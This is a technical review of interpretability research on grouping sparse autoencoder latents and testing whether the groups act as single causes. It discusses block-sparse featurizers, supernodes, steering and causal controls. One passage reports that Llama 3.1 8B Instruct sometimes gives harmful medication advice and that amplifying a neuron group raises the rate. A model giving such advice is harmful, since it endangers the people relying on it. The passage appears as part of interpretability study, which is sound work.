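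However, the couplings do not fully separate structure from correlation. Suppose that smoke and siren latents fire together because of fires. If the dictionary has a latent for fire, that latent can account for their link in the model. Otherwise, a direct coupling between smoke and sirens will remain, even though they are different concepts. The study describes grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the signal.

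### Building groups into the dictionary

An alternative is to make the group the basic element of the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call the resulting tool a block-sparse featurizer. It replaces single directions with blocks of $b$ directions and models an activation vector as

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Two of the three versions keep the $k$ blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length, $\|z_g\|$, and set the others to zero. The third uses a penalty to shrink the blocks. Within an active block, every coordinate can take any value, positive or negative.

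A block of two directions can represent a whole circle, because moving around the circle changes the two coordinates but not the length of the vector they form. Rotating the axes within a block also leaves the length and the reconstruction unchanged. No single direction in the block is privileged, so the unit is the whole plane or space that the directions span.

Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial mixtures of lines and manifolds. They matched each feature to the block that best predicted when the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's variation that block reconstructed. The three versions of the tool scored 0.93 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The data followed the tool's assumptions, so the test shows that blocks work when those assumptions hold.

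For DINOv3, a large vision model whose true features are unknown, the researchers counted how many bits each tool needed to describe an activation. Blocks save bits because identifying a block also identifies its members. Choosing one of four blocks of two directions takes 2 bits, while choosing any two of eight separate directions takes $\log_2 28$, or 4.8. Larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, though, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. When the researchers allowed each block 16 dimensions, a typical block still used only about three.

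InceptionV1, an older image model, provides a clearer case. Earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, and SAE latents that fill the gaps between them. A single block of 16 dimensions responded to every orientation. As an artificial curve turned through a full circle, 59 per cent of the variation in the block followed a pattern that repeated once per turn, 18 per cent a pattern that repeated twice, and 12 per cent a pattern that repeated three times. The pattern that repeats twice may explain why some of the neurons do not distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

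A simple circle may be incomplete for language models too. Fel and colleagues note that language models doing modular addition have similar repeating patterns, and cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The circle for months could then represent the month without being where the model does the addition. Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks are a poor match for language and video, whose features may be organised by hierarchy or time.

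### Blocks can split and merge features too

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested one version independently on 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved. Their setup was generous, with 256 blocks of three dimensions and the correct number of active blocks. They also grouped an SAE's latents after training, using two methods based on how the latents fire. In one dataset the features were active independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The scores are the share of each feature's variation recovered:

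| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The fall in the two middle rows is what we would expect from correlational co-activation, because grouping methods merge latents for separate features that occur together. Partial correlation did better because, like Ising couplings, it accounts for indirect links through other latents, but it did not remove the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for real vision models, with little success.

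The correlations did not affect the blocks, but some features were split between two blocks, even when the features were independent and there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually captured different, nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold. Because representing a feature often required both, they fired together more often than chance, though not very often. A researcher would then have to look for co-activating blocks instead of co-activating features.

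The set of features that split varied between training runs. Each feature was recovered by a single block in at least one of ten runs, so one block was able to represent any of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for the same feature, which raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

Because every block had three dimensions, a block also sometimes represented up to three unrelated straight-line features. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions did not solve this, because training assigned features to blocks of the wrong size and could not move them later. Researchers therefore still need a test, such as irreducibility, to tell whether a block represents one manifold or several features sharing a space.

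### Guiding groups with labels

Guided group featurizers use human labels to gather a concept into one block. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) trained them on DINOv3 using photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories. They initialized a block for each category from the model's activations inside the outlines. During later training, they rewarded one block per category for reconstructing the difference between an object and its background, and one for responding in the right place.

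With 4,096 blocks, guidance doubled the share of that difference that a single block reconstructed, from 21.37 to 42.77 per cent. But it made reconstruction less accurate overall, reducing the variation explained from 80.35 to 76.94 per cent. In a smaller version with 75 blocks, AI reviewers compared pairs of image regions to which the same block responded strongly. They found a specific shared meaning in 93.4 per cent of pairs with guidance and 59.9 per cent without. A different AI reviewer gave lower scores but also rated the guided blocks higher.

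Some of the benefit extended to categories that the researchers left out of the guidance. One guided block detected an object from one of these categories in 66.1 per cent of the image regions that contained it, while an unguided block detected it in 57.2 per cent, with similar false alarm rates. However, the researchers used labels after training to choose the best block for each of these categories.

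Guidance requires someone to outline the objects, and it builds that person's categories into the groups. If DINOv3 represented a baseball glove's shape and leather as two independent features, guided training would still reward putting both in one block. Even with that reward, more than half of the difference between an object and its background remained outside the chosen block.

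## Does a group of features act as a single cause?

A group of latents can reconstruct activation vectors well even if its members have quite different effects on the network's output. Researchers who steer the group as a whole, or draw it as one node in a circuit, assume that a single number, such as the group's total activation, is enough to predict the group's effect. Work on causal inference gives an exact condition for when this assumption holds, but experiments on groups of latents have so far tested only part of that condition.

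### When one number can replace several

Total cholesterol is a standard example. In a simplified version, it is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. One person may have 160 units of LDL and 40 of HDL, while another has 120 and 80. Both have a total of 200, but the first is at greater risk.

Raising someone's total cholesterol by 20 has no single effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which of the two kinds of cholesterol went up. Two drug trials could lower the total by the same amount and get opposite results, and both results could be correct. The total may still predict heart disease in a population where the two kinds usually occur in similar proportions.

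For a group of latents, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ be the members' activations, $g(x)$ the number that summarises them and $y$ the output. Following Pearl's notation, $do(x)$ means that someone sets the activations to $x$ instead of waiting for them to occur. The summary can replace the members if, for every pair of settings $x$ and $x'$,

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; p(y \mid do(x)) = p(y \mid do(x'))$$

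Any two settings with the same summary must have the same effects when someone imposes them. In a language model, $y$ could be the scores of all possible next tokens. The condition must hold on every input the claim covers, whatever the rest of the network is doing.

### A sum that hides opposed effects

Suppose that each unit of latent $a$ raises a token's score by 2, and each unit of latent $b$ lowers it by 1. The combined effect is $2a - b$, and a total activation of 3 can mean very different things:

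| Activation of $a$ | Activation of $b$ | Total | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | +6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Co-activation can hide the problem. If the two latents always fire with equal strength, a total of 3 always means 1.5 each, and the effect is always +1.5. The total then predicts the output perfectly on ordinary text. It also predicts the effect of raising both latents equally, since each extra unit of the total adds half a unit to the score. The prediction fails only when someone changes one latent without the other.

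The weighted sum $2a - b$ satisfies the condition, but only because it is the effect itself. Any group would pass if researchers could choose the summary after seeing a single output. The condition is harder to meet when they fix the summary in advance or consider several outputs. Suppose the same two latents also change a second token's score by $a + b$. No single weighted sum can then replace the two latents. For example, the settings (0, 0) and (1, 2) both give $2a - b = 0$, but the second score changes by 0 with the first setting and by 3 with the other.

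When effects are linear, each latent's effect is a list of changes, one for each possible output token. A single number can replace the group only if all these lists are multiples of one another, so that the members' effects differ only in size or sign. In Suvorikova and colleagues' formula, this means the cosine between any two members' effects must be 1 or −1, which even perfect co-activation does not ensure.

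The summary may also be several numbers, or something other than a sum. For example, the angle on Engels and colleagues' weekday circle nearly meets the condition, because Mistral's answer depended on the angle even at points off the circle.

### Causal abstraction

Joshi and colleagues take their geometric definition of a feature from Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose theory of causal abstraction extends the idea to whole networks. The theory compares a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, with a simpler one, such as "find the state, then find its capital". Each variable in the simple model corresponds to a group of components in the network, and a rule translates the group's activations into the variable's value.

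The simple model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always agree. One is to change the components, run the network and translate the result. The other is to translate the change, make it in the simple model and run that instead. If $F$ is the network, $H$ the simple model, and $g$ and $h$ the rules for translating causes and outputs, then

$$H(g(x)) = h(F(x))$$

for every setting $x$ that the claim covers. This is possible only if the group satisfies the aggregation condition for the translated outputs. Otherwise two settings with the same $g(x)$ would have different results, and $H$ would need two answers to the same question.

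In a typical experiment, called an interchange intervention, researchers ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and, in a separate run, the capital of the state containing Oakland. They copy the activations of the supposed "state" group from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the group represents the state, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento.

This method uses only activations that the network produced itself, so it avoids combinations that later layers may never have encountered. But it would also never create the setting (3, 0) for two latents that always fire equally, so their total would pass the test. That result may be acceptable for describing the network's behaviour on ordinary text, but it is less reassuring for steering, which pushes latents beyond their usual range and proportions.

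### Groups that extend through the layers

Deng and colleagues tested whether groups found by co-activation have predictable effects. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 latents at each layer. They built the groups from short prompts containing three worked examples and a question. In one prompt, the examples give the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and the question is about the capital of China.

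For each prompt, they kept every latent that was among the five most active in its layer on at least one token. They correlated the activations of latents in adjacent layers across the prompt's tokens and linked each pair whose correlation exceeded 0.9. They then removed dense latents, which are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large body of text, and treated each connected component of the remaining graph as a group.

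To see which groups mattered, the researchers ablated each one and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using a standard measure called KL divergence. Two or three groups usually had much larger effects than the others. Some corresponded to what Deng and colleagues call a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". The study covered three tasks:

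- *Country facts*: the capital, currency and language of 10 countries.
- *Word translation*: 11 English words in Spanish, French and German.
- *Verb transformation*: the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter of 8 verbs.

The main test was steering. The researchers ablated the group for something in the question, amplified the group for an alternative and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about the country's main language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71 per cent, and Yoruba and Igbo were also among its top answers. Average success rates varied widely:

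| What the researchers switched | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The steering questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups, so the effects do not depend on one particular wording. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results of 93, 97 and 92 per cent on country facts.

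In the verb task, steering towards the first letter worked 81 per cent of the time, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads, which their method does not cover, handle these relations. Other failures suggest that a group was mislabelled. Steering towards the past tense of "sink" sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", as though the group represented words beginning with S.

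### How far the steering results go

Latents can easily be highly correlated in such short prompts. Two latents that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1 across the prompt, however strongly each one fires. Yet one might represent communist states and the other might represent words beginning with "Ch". The worked examples help separate general latents from specific ones. In a prompt of 30 tokens, a latent that fires equally on all four countries has a correlation of only about 0.47 with one that fires only on China. But latents for different properties that distinguish China from the three example countries can still end up in one group.

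Links between layers are also hard to interpret, because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so SAEs at adjacent layers analyse nearly the same vector. A long chain of latents may therefore be one feature that the SAEs recover repeatedly, instead of several features that work together. That would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that the group for China extends through nearly every layer. The steering effects would still be real, but they would be weak evidence about features that are active together within a layer.

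The researchers also selected groups partly by hand because the automatic labels were unreliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. For country facts, they chose groups whose ablation changed the answer in a sensible way. For example, after they ablated the group chosen for China, the most likely answers to the question about its capital were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome.

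No single group worked this way in the other two tasks, so Deng and colleagues merged several. For countries and translations, they then kept only the latents that recurred across prompts about the same concept or relation. For verbs, they used a separate group for each prompt because that gave the best steering. They acknowledge these choices and propose an algorithm to replace them. Because they based the choices partly on the groups' effects, the success rates measure what well-chosen groups can do, not how often co-activation alone would find such a group.

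For country facts, the researchers also steered with only the latent whose ablation had the largest effect. That latent alone achieved most of the effect, succeeding 83 per cent of the time for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both, compared with 96, 93 and 90 per cent for the groups. Deng and colleagues conclude that concepts are distributed across populations of latents. That may be true, but a group also lets the researcher push harder and in more layers, which could produce the same gain.

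Finally, they tested specificity by removing groups and checking how well the model answered other questions. Its accuracy without intervention was 100 per cent. "Other questions" in the same task excludes those that share the concept-relation pair whose groups they removed:

| Task the removed groups came from | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
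| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country groups are fairly specific, but the verb groups are not, since removing a group specific to "sink" would not affect whether the model knows the capital of Japan.

Even the best results do not establish the aggregation condition, because the researchers raised or lowered all the members of a group together and didn't test whether different mixtures of members with the same total have the same effect. The country groups are useful for changing the model's answers, but their members may still have different effects.

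### Supernodes in attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how active latents influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. The latents come from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce each MLP's output from its input. One latent can contribute to several later layers.

In a well-known example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made a graph for this prompt in Gemma-2-2B and found 1,182 latents above their cut-off. A graph of that size is too large to read, so researchers merge latents with similar roles into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The simplified graph shows Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together leading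 to Austin.

Anthropic's researchers formed these groups by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that such manual grouping relies on the texts that activate each latent most strongly and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Annotating one graph can take one or two hours.

A supernode usually describes how a group of features acts in a particular prompt. Birardi and Paulo note that some members respond to unrelated things in other texts, and that researchers include them only for their role in the prompt under study.

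Merging latents can also hide opposed effects. If latents $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example each have an activation of 3, their supernode has a total influence of +3 on the token's score. The merged graph would not show that this is the sum of +6 from one latent and −3 from the other.

### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo automated the process by testing each latent on a few extra prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model wrote short prompts about the question's concepts, such as a sentence about a major city in Texas. Fixed rules then gave each latent a role and a name based on where it fired, and latents with the same role and name formed a supernode.

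The extra prompts can correct a mistaken first reading of what a latent does. On the Dallas question, one latent seemed to respond to the word "is". On the other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". The rules therefore classified it as promoting "capital" as the next word. For this graph, the method grouped 458 latents into eight supernodes.

To test the groups, the researchers tried to replace one answer with another by suppressing the supernodes for one entity and amplifying those for another. They did the same with random latents, matching the number of latents and their layers, and drawing only from outside the relevant supernodes:

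| Question | Pairs of entities | Success with supernodes | Success with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A stricter baseline used the most influential latents in the graph, regardless of their meaning, and matched the supernodes' total influence. It succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of pairs for state capitals and 4.4 per cent for authors, so the number of latents and their overall influence do not alone explain the supernodes' success.

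To test each method at its best, the researchers searched for a good steering strength for each pair of entities. They also tried steering the supernodes for the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin), individually and in combination. Using all three was the best choice for only 15 per cent of state-capital pairs, and leaving out the input supernodes usually helped. Steering with every relevant feature can therefore work less well than steering with a smaller group.

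Success with the answer supernodes is also weaker evidence than success with the others, because latents that directly promote "Austin" should make the model output "Austin" whether or not they are a unit. Latents for Texas provide a better test because later layers still have to compute the capital.

### Keeping opposed effects apart

Arora and colleagues built a rule against mixed effects into ADAG. Their experiments used the MLP's neurons instead of learned latents, but the grouping method would work for either. For each neuron, they calculated two lists: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely output token. If $u$ is the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and $v$ the similarity between their output lists, their overall similarity on one prompt is

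$$s = \frac{2\,\max(0,u)\,\max(0,v)}{\max(0,u) + \max(0,v)}$$

The value is zero when either list has no positive similarity. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the output in opposite directions might have $u = 0.9$ and $v = -0.8$. Averaging $u$ and $v$ would give 0.05, but this formula gives zero. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and groups the neurons by spectral clustering, with the number of groups chosen by hand.

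The researchers scored the groups on how evenly sized they were, how well they separated neurons with different roles, and how often two members had opposite effects on every output token considered. On questions about state capitals, at most 0.1 per cent of pairs within groups had fully opposed effects, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for simpler clustering methods.

Separation was weaker, as measured by the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, distinct groups and near 0 when members are no closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The rule removes the worst mixtures, but many groups are still poorly separated.

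Ablating some groups had the expected effects. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Ablating a group that promoted the first token of a capital's name made "Texas" the top answer, as though the model had computed the state but not its capital. Most other groups made little difference when ablated alone.

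A second experiment shows that correlation can be a poor guide to the effect of an intervention. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about medication. The baseline rate was 28 per cent. Turning off a group of 51 neurons reduced the rate to zero, and doubling the group's activation raised it to 52 per cent. Yet across variants of the prompt, the group had more influence when harmful advice was less common, with a correlation of −0.41, which on its own would suggest that the group protects against such advice.

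Turning off another group, of 38 neurons, raised the rate of harmful advice to 56 per cent. Doubling it also raised the rate above the baseline, to 38 per cent, but the margins of error make this second increase uncertain. If the second increase is real, doubling the group does not simply have the opposite effect to turning it off.

### Grouping by meaning

Other automated methods group latents by what they seem to mean. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly, each weighted by the latent's activation there. The distance between two latents is the least work needed to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other.

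For example, suppose one latent fires equally on "Dallas" and "Houston", and another fires equally on "Dallas" and "Austin". Half the weight stays on "Dallas" and the other half moves from "Houston" to "Austin", so the distance between the latents is half the distance between the "Houston" and "Austin" contexts. Because the method compares contexts, it can compare latents from different layers, whose decoder directions may not be comparable.

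To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model describe half the members of a group, then pick out the other half from a mixture that included members of other groups. The language model scored 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the model and the size of the circuit. For groups formed by similarity of decoder direction, it scored 0.52 to 0.72. These scores measure whether members share a meaning that a language model can recognise. Interventions would be needed to show whether the members also have the same effects.

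Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. A language model describes each latent from example texts and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups the latents by reading the descriptions. In one test, another language model had to use a group's description to find the one member among 10 latents. In the other, it had to find the 5 texts out of 10 that activated the group's members:

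| Who formed the groups | Finding the right latent | Finding the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, using the top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, using the top 100 latents | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Human researchers | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The language model's advantage over human researchers on the first test is hard to interpret, because the model grouped latents by comparing their descriptions and the test gave higher scores to groups whose members had similar descriptions. Human researchers may have grouped latents for reasons that the descriptions do not capture, such as their position in the circuit. The two did about equally well on the second test, which depends less on the wording of the descriptions.

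Patel and colleagues also tested for causal effects, using 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state that contains a city. The method found a supernode for that step in 97 of them. Turning the supernode off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability, even on questions the model had answered incorrectly. This is good evidence that groups found by meaning can have causal effects. The method did less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

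### Controls for a causal claim

Any large intervention can disrupt a network, so researchers should compare ablating a group with ablating random groups of the same size. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four tasks, random groups suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did, but rarely produced the new answer. So suppressing the original answer is weak evidence that a group is a unit. Producing a specific, correct replacement is much better evidence, because random damage is unlikely to do that. This strengthens Deng and colleagues' results on country facts.

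Random groups also need to match the tested group in more than size. Thousands of an SAE's latents are inactive on any given input, and ablating them changes nothing, so random groups should contain active latents from the same layers as the tested group, preferably with similar total influence. To test whether a group's members belong together, researchers could also build control groups by taking a few members from each of several groups.

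Ablating single members shows whether one latent produces most of the effect. But a single ablation can also mislead, depending on how the network combines the members. In each row below, two latents both start with an activation of 1. The interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

| How the output depends on the latents | Effect of removing either | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
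|---|---|---|---|
| Their sum, $a + b$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The larger one, $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Their product, $a \times b$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the output depends on the larger activation, each latent is a backup for the other, so both look useless until someone removes them together. When it depends on the product, each looks as important as the whole pair. For a group $G$ of any size, the same calculation is

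$$I(G) = E(G) - \sum_{j \in G} E(j)$$

where $E(G)$ is the effect of ablating the whole group and $E(j)$ the effect of ablating member $j$ alone.

The table also shows that "single cause" can mean either that the latents are interchangeable or that the network uses them jointly. The sum has no interaction, but it satisfies the aggregation condition because only the total matters and one latent can substitute for the other. The product has an interaction, but the total is no longer an adequate summary, since activations of (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total but give products of 0 and 1. An interaction can therefore support a claim of joint use, but it does not show that the latents are interchangeable.

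KL divergence, which Deng and colleagues used, can make two latents appear to interact when their effects on the output scores simply add up. It is roughly proportional to the square of a small change in the scores. If two latents each change the scores in the same way by the same small amount, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of the separate effects. Measuring changes in the scores directly avoids this mistake. Testing every pair also takes a lot of computation in large groups, since 21 latents form 210 pairs and 458 form more than 100,000.

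Researchers need to test the aggregation condition separately by changing the mixture while keeping the summary constant. For example, they could lower one member and raise another so that the total stays the same, then compare the outputs. Scaling all the members together, as in the steering experiments above, cannot show whether the total is an adequate summary. ADAG's lists of output effects allow a quick first check, because the members' lists should be nearly proportional if one number can replace them. Philosophers of science have a further test, mutual manipulability, which also requires that changing the behaviour of the whole changes its parts.

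Passing these tests would still not show that researchers had found the only correct group. Joshi and colleagues warn that an ablation can show an effect on the tested prompts without showing that the effect has a unique location. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment with Dallas, for example, a human annotator had grouped 21 latents from the Dallas graph into five supernodes, while the automatic method grouped 458 into eight. The researchers used each version to redirect answers for the other 49 states to Austin. The human groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40, so this test gives almost no reason to prefer one set of boundaries to the other.

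## Does a group keep its members when the context changes?

Deng and colleagues kept only latents that recurred across prompts, which assumes that researchers can recognise a group when it appears again. A group could count as the same if it has the same active members, the same relative strengths among them, the same meaning (it responds to the same property of the input) or the same effect on the output.

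An invented group of five latents, A to E, shows how these can come apart. In weather reports all five fire on "cold", with activations of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. There they represent low temperature and raise the score of "ice" as a later word. The table compares four other texts with that baseline:

| Where "cold" appears | Activations of A to E | Members | Relative strengths | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
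| A recipe for cold soup | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| A story about an unfriendly host | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Same | Same | Different | Different: raises "stare" |
| A puzzle about opposites | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Same | Same | Same | Different: raises "hot" |
| A report from the Arctic, where a new latent F replaces E | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | Different | Nearly the same | Same | Same |

Labeling the group requires its meaning to stay the same across contexts, and steering with it requires its effect to stay the same, but co-activation counts don't measure meaning or effect. The same latents are active in the recipe as in the weather reports (a Jaccard similarity of 1), although the cosine similarity between their activations is only 0.62.

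### Adding adjectives to a noun

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests whether a group of latents keeps its members when a phrase becomes more specific. It calls the set of latents active on an input that input's signature. If a signature were a list of the input's properties, the signature of "yellow shovel" would contain every latent in the signature of "shovel", plus some for "yellow", because a yellow shovel has all the properties of a shovel.

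They first used artificial data to check that SAEs can behave this way. They placed 10, 50 or 100 features in a 50-dimensional space, made each one independently active on a fifth of inputs, and trained ReLU SAEs on the resulting data. They then presented two features separately and together, and compared the joint signature with the union of the separate ones. The two sets overlapped closely on average, with Jaccard similarities typically between 0.8 and 1. When narrow SAEs failed, they usually failed to activate expected latents and seldom activated unexpected ones.

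Larger simulations, with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, gave similar results once the SAEs were wide enough. However, an SAE may score well without separating the features. Bolik and colleagues point out that a very narrow SAE may activate the same few latents for many inputs, which would make its signatures combine as unions anyway.

For real language models, they built 200 sequences by hand, each starting from a noun and adding up to five adjectives of colour, size, condition and the like. They inserted each phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and compared only the latents active on the noun itself. If $S_0$ is the signature of the bare noun and $S_k$ its signature after $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

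$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

If 80 latents fire on "shovel" and 24 of them do not fire on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30 per cent. Latents that fire on the word only in "yellow shovel" do not affect the figure.

The noun typically lost 20 to 60 per cent of its latents. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and was usually greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective removed about half. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

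The first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it changes the representation from an isolated noun to a described one, and that later adjectives alter this representation less. Some of the loss may also be correct behaviour. A latent for "the word straight after *a*" should stop firing on "shovel" when "yellow" comes between "a" and "shovel", and a second adjective would not change it further.

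SAEs that always activate a fixed number of latents cannot pass this test. If a TopK SAE activates 32 latents per token and "yellow" adds five to the noun's signature, five of the original 32 must drop out, even if the SAE has learned both concepts well. This limit affects the GPT-2 results, but the Gemma SAEs don't have it and they lost latents too.

### What happened to the lost latents

Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to activation vectors from earlier layers, to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the latents lost in middle layers had been active earlier, mostly on the noun. The share was lower for latents lost in early or late layers. In Llama, the share was near 40 per cent across all layers.

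They interpret this as a sign that the model still uses many of the lost latents and that an SAE captures only one point in the computation. The evidence shows only that the information was detectable earlier, not that the model used it. An ablation at the earlier layer would test whether it did.

They also examined each latent's pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before it cuts off low values. A strongly negative pre-activation suggests that something in the vector opposes the latent, while one near zero suggests that the vector has little to do with it. Among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80 per cent were near zero on the noun and few were clearly negative. For these SAEs, "near zero" includes anything just below the latent's learned threshold, so a latent can count as lost after a very small drop. In Mistral, by contrast, nearly all such latents were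 negative, and in GPT-2 few were in either range.

Interference is an obvious possible cause of the loss, since a direction for "yellow" may overlap negatively with one of the latents for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation vector. When the mixtures used only positive amounts, the Gemma SAEs lost latents at realistic rates in some early and middle layers, but the loss did not grow with depth as it did with real adjectives. In the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral SAEs, every kind of mixture caused heavy losses, even though real adjectives had affected all the models to a similar degree. They conclude that interference probably contributes but doesn't explain the whole loss. Their mixtures were also as long as the original vector, a much larger disturbance than one might expect from a single adjective, so even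 the matching rates are weak evidence for interference.

Absorption could also stop some of the noun's latents from activating. If it were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, should have shown a different pattern from the other SAEs, but they did not. However, all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3 models and all the others were for different models, so a difference between the models could have offset a difference between the SAE designs.

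The experiment covers one kind of change, and Bolik and colleagues caution that paraphrases or other changes of meaning may behave differently. They mostly studied the residual stream and did not test every SAE design. Their signatures also contain every latent that fires on a noun, so a tightly linked group within a signature could stay intact while loosely connected latents appear or drop out, and the overall loss rate would not show this.

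### New texts with the same content

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) made a smaller change, keeping the content and varying the wording. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They gave the model the examples but no description of the latent, so a poor description can't explain a low score.

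They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that unsuitable passages did not explain these failures. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that did activate it.

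Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. It also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. This offers another explanation for Clarke and colleagues' finding that co-activation becomes rarer as SAEs grow, because latents that fail to activate more often when they should will also activate together less often.

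Tian and colleagues measured latents one at a time, but they propose using their method to study groups that together represent a concept reliably. If five latents each have a sensitivity of 0.86 and miss passages independently, all five will fire on only 47 per cent of suitable passages, since $0.86^5 \approx 0.47$, but at least one will fire on almost every passage. A researcher who requires all five to fire will therefore often miss the group, while one who accepts any member will nearly always detect it but will also include texts that suit only that member. In practice, misses are probably not independent.

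Their figures cover an easy selection of latents, which leaves out any that were too rare to supply 15 passages in two million tokens and any that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In the million-latent SAEs, these filters excluded 79 per cent of latents. Latents that need a long stretch of context are the most likely to change with it, and few of them can have passed the filters.

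### New combinations of known concepts

Familiar concepts can also appear in new combinations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of concepts. The simplest version has three concepts, with at most two active at once. The training data pair "red" with "round" and "round" with "large", but never "red" with "large". The test data contain the missing pair.

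A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do well in training by mixing some "round" into its latent for "red", because the two occur together in the training data. The mixture is wrong for something that is red and large but not round. The SAEs failed to recover the concepts in such cases, and training on more data did not solve the problem.

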